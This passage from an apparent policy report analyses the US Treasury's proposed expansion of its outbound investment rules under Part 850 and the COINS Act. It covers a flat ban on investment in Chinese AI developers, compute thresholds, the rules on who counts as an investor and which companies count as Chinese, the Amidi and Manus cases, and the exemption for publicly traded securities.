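The number of ordinary companies affected would depend largely on what counts as developing a system. If Treasury's final rule keeps the exclusion for internal fine-tuning, it would not cover a factory that adapts someone else's model for its own office, but it probably would cover a start-up that adapts the same model and sells the result. As of 2026, a large share of new software companies, in China and elsewhere, sell models adapted in this way.

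A flat ban would also end most routine reporting of AI investments to Treasury. WilmerHale describes the ban as a replacement for the tiered approach, so investors in AI developers would no longer have a category of deals that are legal but must be reported. The notices Treasury had received by October concerned the AI and semiconductor industries. For AI, it would lose much of this new source of information about where American money goes.

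### Whether a flat ban is justified

According to Rhodium Group, the main reason for dropping the thresholds is that AI is advancing too fast for one benchmark to separate advanced models from the rest. The amount of computing used to train past models supports this. OpenAI's GPT-3, published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. That already exceeds the threshold for notice. DeepSeek-V3 matched leading American models of its time on many standard tests with a third of the computing needed to trigger the prohibition.

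Two other developments weaken the link between training compute and ability. A small model trained on a larger model's answers can gain some of the larger model's skill with much less training compute. Models can also give better answers by doing more computing when they answer a question, which training compute doesn't include.

The test of intended use also has a weakness, because a government can take over a civilian system. A flat ban would avoid this problem and spare investors from estimating computing operations or judging a founder's intentions, but they would still have to find out whether a product contains a model and who developed it.

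Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supports the proposal on broader grounds. He told the Associated Press that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". If this is right, it justifies restricting some investments, but it doesn't follow that Treasury should treat a shop's recommendation software like a military targeting system.

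The argument from efficiency has a similar gap. It shows that 10^25 is a poor dividing line in 2026, but Treasury could lower the line, revise it every year or add a test of what models can do. It could also require notice for the systems it knows least about. None of these options is perfect, since a test of abilities, for instance, would need someone to run it on a private company's unreleased model. Still, the weakness of one threshold is not a sufficient reason to prohibit investment in every developer.

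The Commerce Department took a different approach a few weeks later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from its Bureau of Industry and Security, tightened licensing for overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". An overseas data center could therefore provide computing power for a Chinese retailer's recommender without a license under that requirement, while Treasury's proposal would bar an American fund from buying a covered stake in a start-up that develops such systems.

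Treasury could reply that Commerce can exempt a particular use of a data center, whereas an investor supports a whole company, which can move its engineers and money to other work. Part 850 covers investments that the investor knows will lead the company into a restricted activity, but not unexpected changes of direction after the deal. That possibility is a good reason to worry about start-ups with skilled AI teams, but a much weaker reason to worry about a company that makes delivery robots and has never trained anything larger than the model that steers them.

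The COINS Act also gives critics a legal argument, because it tells Treasury to choose, where practicable, the least burdensome alternative that achieves its regulatory objectives. The strength of that argument depends on how Treasury states those objectives. If it wants to keep American money and expertise away from Chinese AI in general, only a broad ban would achieve that. But if its concern is AI that strengthens China's military, intelligence and surveillance services, Treasury needs to explain why requiring notice for small civilian systems would not be enough. This narrower aim is closer to the one behind Biden's original order, and it makes the proposal look broader than its justification.

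### The hardware behind AI

A company that makes memory chips or optical links may not develop an AI system, so the SI ban might not apply to it. Treasury would cover much of this hardware separately. According to Rhodium Group, the proposal prohibits investment in companies working on high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that sit close to a processor and feed it data quickly. AI processors need this memory because they spend much of their time moving a model's parameters in and out of storage. A shortage can limit how many useful AI processors a country produces.

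The proposal would also prohibit investment in photonic integrated circuits, optical components, and "co-packaged optics" (optical links placed in the same package as a chip), all of which carry data as light. Large AI data centers connect thousands of processors that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave them idle. Investment in interconnects for high-performance computing would require only notice.

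Work on any other chip, including testing and assembly, would also be notifiable, so Treasury keeps a graded approach for chips but would abandon it for AI. An American fund could still invest in a Chinese maker of simple washing machine chips if it told Treasury. But it might not be able to invest at all in a washing machine company that had trained a small model to choose the right cycle.

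## Which investors, deals and companies are covered

The program imposes duties on an American over a Chinese company's AI work only if the investor, the deal and the company all meet its definitions. A California fund that buys a tenth of a Beijing start-up is an easy case, because the fund is American, it is buying shares, and the start-up is based in China. Cases are harder when one of these facts changes, for instance when a foreign subsidiary buys the shares or the start-up has moved abroad. Coverage also depends on what the investor knew about the company and whether an exception applies.

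### Who is investing

Part 850 applies to "US persons," meaning American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized under US law, and anyone in the United States. A foreign subsidiary is not a US person, but its American parent must report the subsidiary's notifiable deals and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent prohibited ones. A US person counts as the parent if it holds more than half the subsidiary's votes or, when the subsidiary is a fund, serves as its general partner or investment adviser.

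The program's first penalty, a $200,000 fine over a robotics investment, came under this rule. According to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), a Chinese fund controlled by the American company Amidi made an unreported investment of about $92,478 in the Shanghai company Noematrix on April 19, 2025. The fine was more than twice that amount. Amidi's group includes the Plug and Play Tech Center. Treasury didn't announce the July penalty until October 7, 2026, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026). Other American parent companies may have missed the same duty, because a Chinese fund buying into a Chinese company hardly looks like outbound investment.

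An investment firm can avoid that responsibility by giving up control. In 2023 the American venture firm Sequoia Capital announced that it would split off its Chinese arm, now called HongShan. As a separate firm, HongShan can invest in Chinese AI without reporting to Treasury, though the rules still apply to Americans who work there or put money into its funds.

Part 850 forbids an American at a foreign firm to "knowingly direct" a deal that would be prohibited for a US person. An American partner in a London fund can't vote to approve such a deal but can step aside and let the other partners decide. The COINS Act also covers directing notifiable deals, according to the law firm Sidley (2026), but exempts cases where the foreign firm is only buying a passive stake in another foreign fund. Under Treasury's proposal, American executives would personally have to report the notifiable deals they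 direct. Rhodium Group expects this to complicate recusals. The London partner could also have to report a deal that the fund regards as confidential.

### Which deals count

Buying shares is the most common covered transaction. Part 850 also covers convertible debt, loans that carry a share of profits or a board seat, joint ventures, and buying or building facilities in China for a listed activity. An American who invests in a foreign fund as a limited partner, supplying money without managing it, may be covered. Ordinary bank loans and sales of goods are not covered. Covington (2025) calls the COINS Act's definition "essentially identical" to Part 850's and notes that Treasury can resolve any inconsistencies by regulation.

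The list only partly fits the program's rationale. Biden justified the restrictions mainly by the management help and contacts that come with American money. But an American who gives a Beijing start-up the same help for a cash fee does not make a covered transaction. A fund that buys existing shares from another shareholder does, even if it never speaks to the founders and the start-up receives nothing. Regulators can find share purchases more easily than conversations, which is a practical reason to cover purchases but not advice.

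The proposal isn't retroactive, according to *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*. If the California fund buys its shares before the new rules take effect, it wouldn't have to sell them. Buying more in the start-up's next financing round would be a new deal, which the rules might block, and the fund's percentage stake would then shrink as others invest.

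### When a company counts as Chinese

Under Part 850, a company is tied to China if it is incorporated, headquartered or mainly run there, or if Chinese persons together hold at least 50 percent of its votes, board voting power or equity. The program also covers a foreign parent that gets more than half its revenue or profit from Chinese companies doing work listed in the rule, or spends more than half its capital or operating budget on them. Covering foreign parents matters because many Chinese start-ups raise money through a holding company in the Cayman Islands.

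Suppose founders who are Chinese citizens own 40 percent of an AI company in Toronto, a Shanghai fund owns 8 percent, and Canadians own the rest. The Chinese share is 48 percent, so the ownership test doesn't cover the company. If the Shanghai fund buys another 2 percent, the Chinese share reaches 50 percent and the test covers the company.

The COINS Act adds companies under the "direction or control" of people or entities tied to a country of concern. According to Rhodium Group, the proposed rule would apply this test wherever a Chinese government body, company, citizen or permanent resident can direct management, "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". If the founders run the Toronto company, it would probably be covered even at 48 percent. The proposal would also widen "principal place of business" to include where a company carries out its main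 activities, even if its official headquarters are elsewhere.

### Benchmark and Manus

Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, released an AI agent in March 2025 that could do tasks such as research with little supervision. The next month, the Californian venture firm Benchmark led a funding round of about $75 million for the company. Semafor reported in May that Treasury was examining the investment, and Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer. Treasury described Amidi's penalty as the program's first, so it had not fined Benchmark by October 2026.

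Rhodium Group says that Treasury "struggled to justify" its review and connects the difficulty to the company's move to Singapore. This can only be part of the explanation, because leaving China in the summer couldn't change whether the April investment was covered. In April, most of the company's staff still worked in China.

Manus's product was probably a greater obstacle. Its agent relied heavily on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Benchmark could argue that Manus hadn't developed a system above Part 850's computing thresholds and didn't intend its agent for a listed use such as surveillance. Treasury could answer that the finished agent included a model trained with far more computing power than the threshold for notice. But that reading would cover almost any app built on a large model, however little work its maker had done.

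The proposed text would remove most of this uncertainty. Its definition of an SI system includes agent software, so Benchmark could no longer rely on the thresholds. Because the company's main activities were in China, the text would have prohibited the April investment.

An investment in Manus after its move to Singapore would be harder to classify. If the company then did most of its work there, the location test might not cover it, but the control test would if a Chinese citizen still directed its management. This would prevent founders from escaping the rules merely by relocating their companies, but it would also discourage American investment in founders who leave China for good, and the United States has reasons to want them working outside China.

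### The Pentagon's list and the added countries

Part 850 already prohibits an otherwise notifiable deal if the Chinese company is on certain government lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names. Treasury proposes to add the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States and a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies. According to Rhodium Group, the ban would also apply if one of the target's affiliates or subsidiaries were listed.

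The proposal would ban investment in AI developers whether or not they were on the 1260H list, so the list would matter more for chips. An American fund could ordinarily buy into a Chinese maker of washing machine chips and report the deal. But if the chip maker had an affiliate on the list, the fund couldn't invest, even if the chip maker did no military work itself.

The number of companies covered therefore depends largely on how "affiliate" is defined. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent, an internet company that owns minority stakes in many start-ups, to the list. Most of those start-ups would be left out if the definition required majority ownership. Under a broad definition, a single listing could close off a large part of China's technology industry to American investors, with no finding about any of the start-ups.

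The COINS Act added five countries besides China, and Treasury's proposal includes all of them except Venezuela. The act names Venezuela only "under the Nicolas Maduro regime" (Pillsbury, 2026). Treasury probably left it out because US forces captured Maduro in January 2026.

Adding the new countries will probably change little at first, because sanctions already block most American investment in them. Russia could become an exception if Washington loosens sanctions further, since the program would still restrict investment in Russian technology companies. The Associated Press noted that Treasury proposed including Russia only days after Trump had waived some sanctions following a diesel deal.

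### What the investor knew

The "reason to know" standard applies to every fact that makes a deal a covered transaction, so the California fund can't protect itself by not asking. If it later learns that the start-up was doing listed work at the time of the deal, it must report the deal under the regulation's section on "post-transaction knowledge" (reproduced in WilmerHale, 2024).

Treasury's proposal keeps a knowledge standard but would also require a fund to find out who can direct a company and whether any affiliate is on a list. When contracts between shareholders are private, this may be harder than estimating training compute.

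### What public-market money may still do

Americans may buy a covered company's publicly traded securities on an exchange in any country, provided they get no rights beyond the usual protections for minority shareholders. On December 23, 2025, Treasury published seven answers to common questions, mostly about this exception, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP's publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026). The answers also cover derivatives linked to such securities, according to Skadden's *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

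Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of large language models, listed their shares in Hong Kong on January 8 and 9, 2026, and each raised more than $500 million. Zhipu had been on the Entity List since January 2025, so Part 850 prohibited Americans from buying its private shares. Once trading began, the exception for publicly traded securities let Americans buy Zhipu's shares on the exchange without telling Treasury. An investor who commits money before a listing needs to take more care, because the exception depends on the security being publicly traded.

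Part 850 exempts a limited partner's commitment to a fund if it is no more than $2 million, or if the fund promises in a binding contract not to use that investor's money for prohibited or notifiable deals. The table shows how these rules apply to a Beijing developer that is on no government list and whose model falls in the notifiable tier.

| What the American investor does | Duty under Part 850 |
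|---|---|
| Buys private shares | Must notify Treasury |
| Buys shares on the Hong Kong exchange | None |
| Buys shares on the exchange and gets a board seat | Must notify Treasury |
| Commits $1 million to a Hong Kong fund as a limited partner | None |
| Commits $10 million, knowing the fund is likely to invest in Chinese AI, without a promise about how it will use the money | Must notify Treasury if the fund invests in the developer |

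The COINS Act also exempts various banking services, including underwriting, clearing and payment processing, according to Pillsbury. An American bank could therefore earn fees for taking a Chinese AI company public, even though an American venture fund could not buy a stake in the company before the listing.

Part 850 has no general minimum for direct investments. The COINS Act lets Treasury exempt deals it considers too small to matter, and the October proposal sets a threshold of $50,000. The Associated Press reports that the whole rule would apply only to investments above that amount, but Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) reports that the exception removes only the duty to notify and leaves small prohibited investments prohibited.

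The act suggests that the exemption is the broader one. Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) explains that deals Treasury deems minimal are not covered transactions, which would exempt them from both the prohibition and the notification requirement. But Treasury decides which deals qualify and could limit the exemption to notifiable ones. The difference is large for AI, because nearly every covered deal would be prohibited and an exemption from notification alone would have almost no effect. A person could legally put $20,000 into a friend's start-up in Shenzhen only under the broader exemption. Amidi's fund invested almost twice the limit, so it would not have qualified under either reading.

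### Has the program changed anything?

*U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023), by Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, provides the best historical count. It uses the commercial database Crunchbase to count disclosed deals between 2015 and 2021. American investors took part in 401 of 2,299 deals, or about 17 percent. Those 401 deals were worth $40.2 billion, 37 percent of all the money raised, but that includes what the Americans' co-investors paid. The count also misses undisclosed deals.

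Weinstein and Luong counted every disclosed AI deal with an American participant, which works out at about 57 a year. Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in 21 months, which is also about 57 a year. The two numbers measure different things, so the match doesn't show that deal-making is unchanged. Treasury's figure covers notices about both chips and AI, and it leaves out prohibited deals and anything too small or too civilian to report.

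American venture investment in China had also collapsed before Biden signed the order that led to the program. It fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook data reported by Reuters in August 2023. Expectation of restrictions may have contributed, but so did Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies and a worldwide fall in venture investment. A comparison of investment before and after January 2025 would therefore not be a good measure of the program's effect unless it accounted for this earlier decline.

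The Amidi fine shows that Treasury will pursue a small investment, but not how often it finds larger ones. Because the fine was for a failure to report, it is even weaker evidence of whether investors obey the prohibitions. In January 2026, Skadden expected the COINS Act to raise compliance risks but have no major effect on investment flows. Treasury proposed banning investment in every AI developer nine months later, so a forecast made today might well be different.

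### If Americans leave, who replaces them?

One objection to the program is that Chinese companies can raise money elsewhere. By Weinstein and Luong's count, 83 percent of the deals had no American participant, even in the years when Americans invested freely. DeepSeek built its V3 model with funding from its founder's hedge fund, without American venture capital. Supporters reply that American investors provide help that other investors don't. This is plausible for a young start-up with few contacts, but much less so for DeepSeek. No published evidence shows how many Chinese AI companies needed that help to succeed.

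A related complaint is that the program stops active investors but lets passive ones through. Someone who buys Zhipu's shares in Hong Kong gives its engineers no advice, so exempting such purchases makes sense if the danger lies in sharing know-how. It makes less sense if money itself speeds up military technology, as some supporters of the October proposal argue. A strong stock market helps listed companies raise more money and lets private investors sell their stakes at a profit, which makes them more willing to fund the next start-up. The president's separate sanctions power could cover listed shares, but only those of companies connected with China's defense or surveillance sectors.

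The exception makes the proposal harder to explain, even though Treasury could defend it on administrative grounds. Policing every index fund would be costly, and most small shareholders have no influence. But Treasury would forbid a venture fund to put $100,000 into a delivery-robot start-up while letting a pension fund buy $100 million of shares in one of China's leading model developers.

Investors in allied countries could also supply the money that US investors can't. In January 2025 the European Commission asked EU members to review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology, but the request didn't restrict any deals. Taiwan has long required approval for investment in mainland China. If most other rich countries don't restrict such investment, a Chinese founder turned away by a California fund can try one in London or Abu Dhabi.

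The proposed rules for American executives would make this somewhat harder, because a foreign fund would have to keep its American partners out of prohibited deals. They might also lead foreign firms to employ fewer Americans in senior positions. Rhodium Group reports fears that the rules would make Americans liabilities and leave European drug companies free to use Chinese research that their American rivals couldn't. Rhodium expects Washington to respond by using the economic security clauses in its recent trade deals to press trading partners to adopt similar controls.

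That pressure might work, but governments would agree more readily to a narrow program than a broad one. A government willing to stop its investors from funding Chinese military AI may not want to stop them from funding every Chinese company that trains a model.
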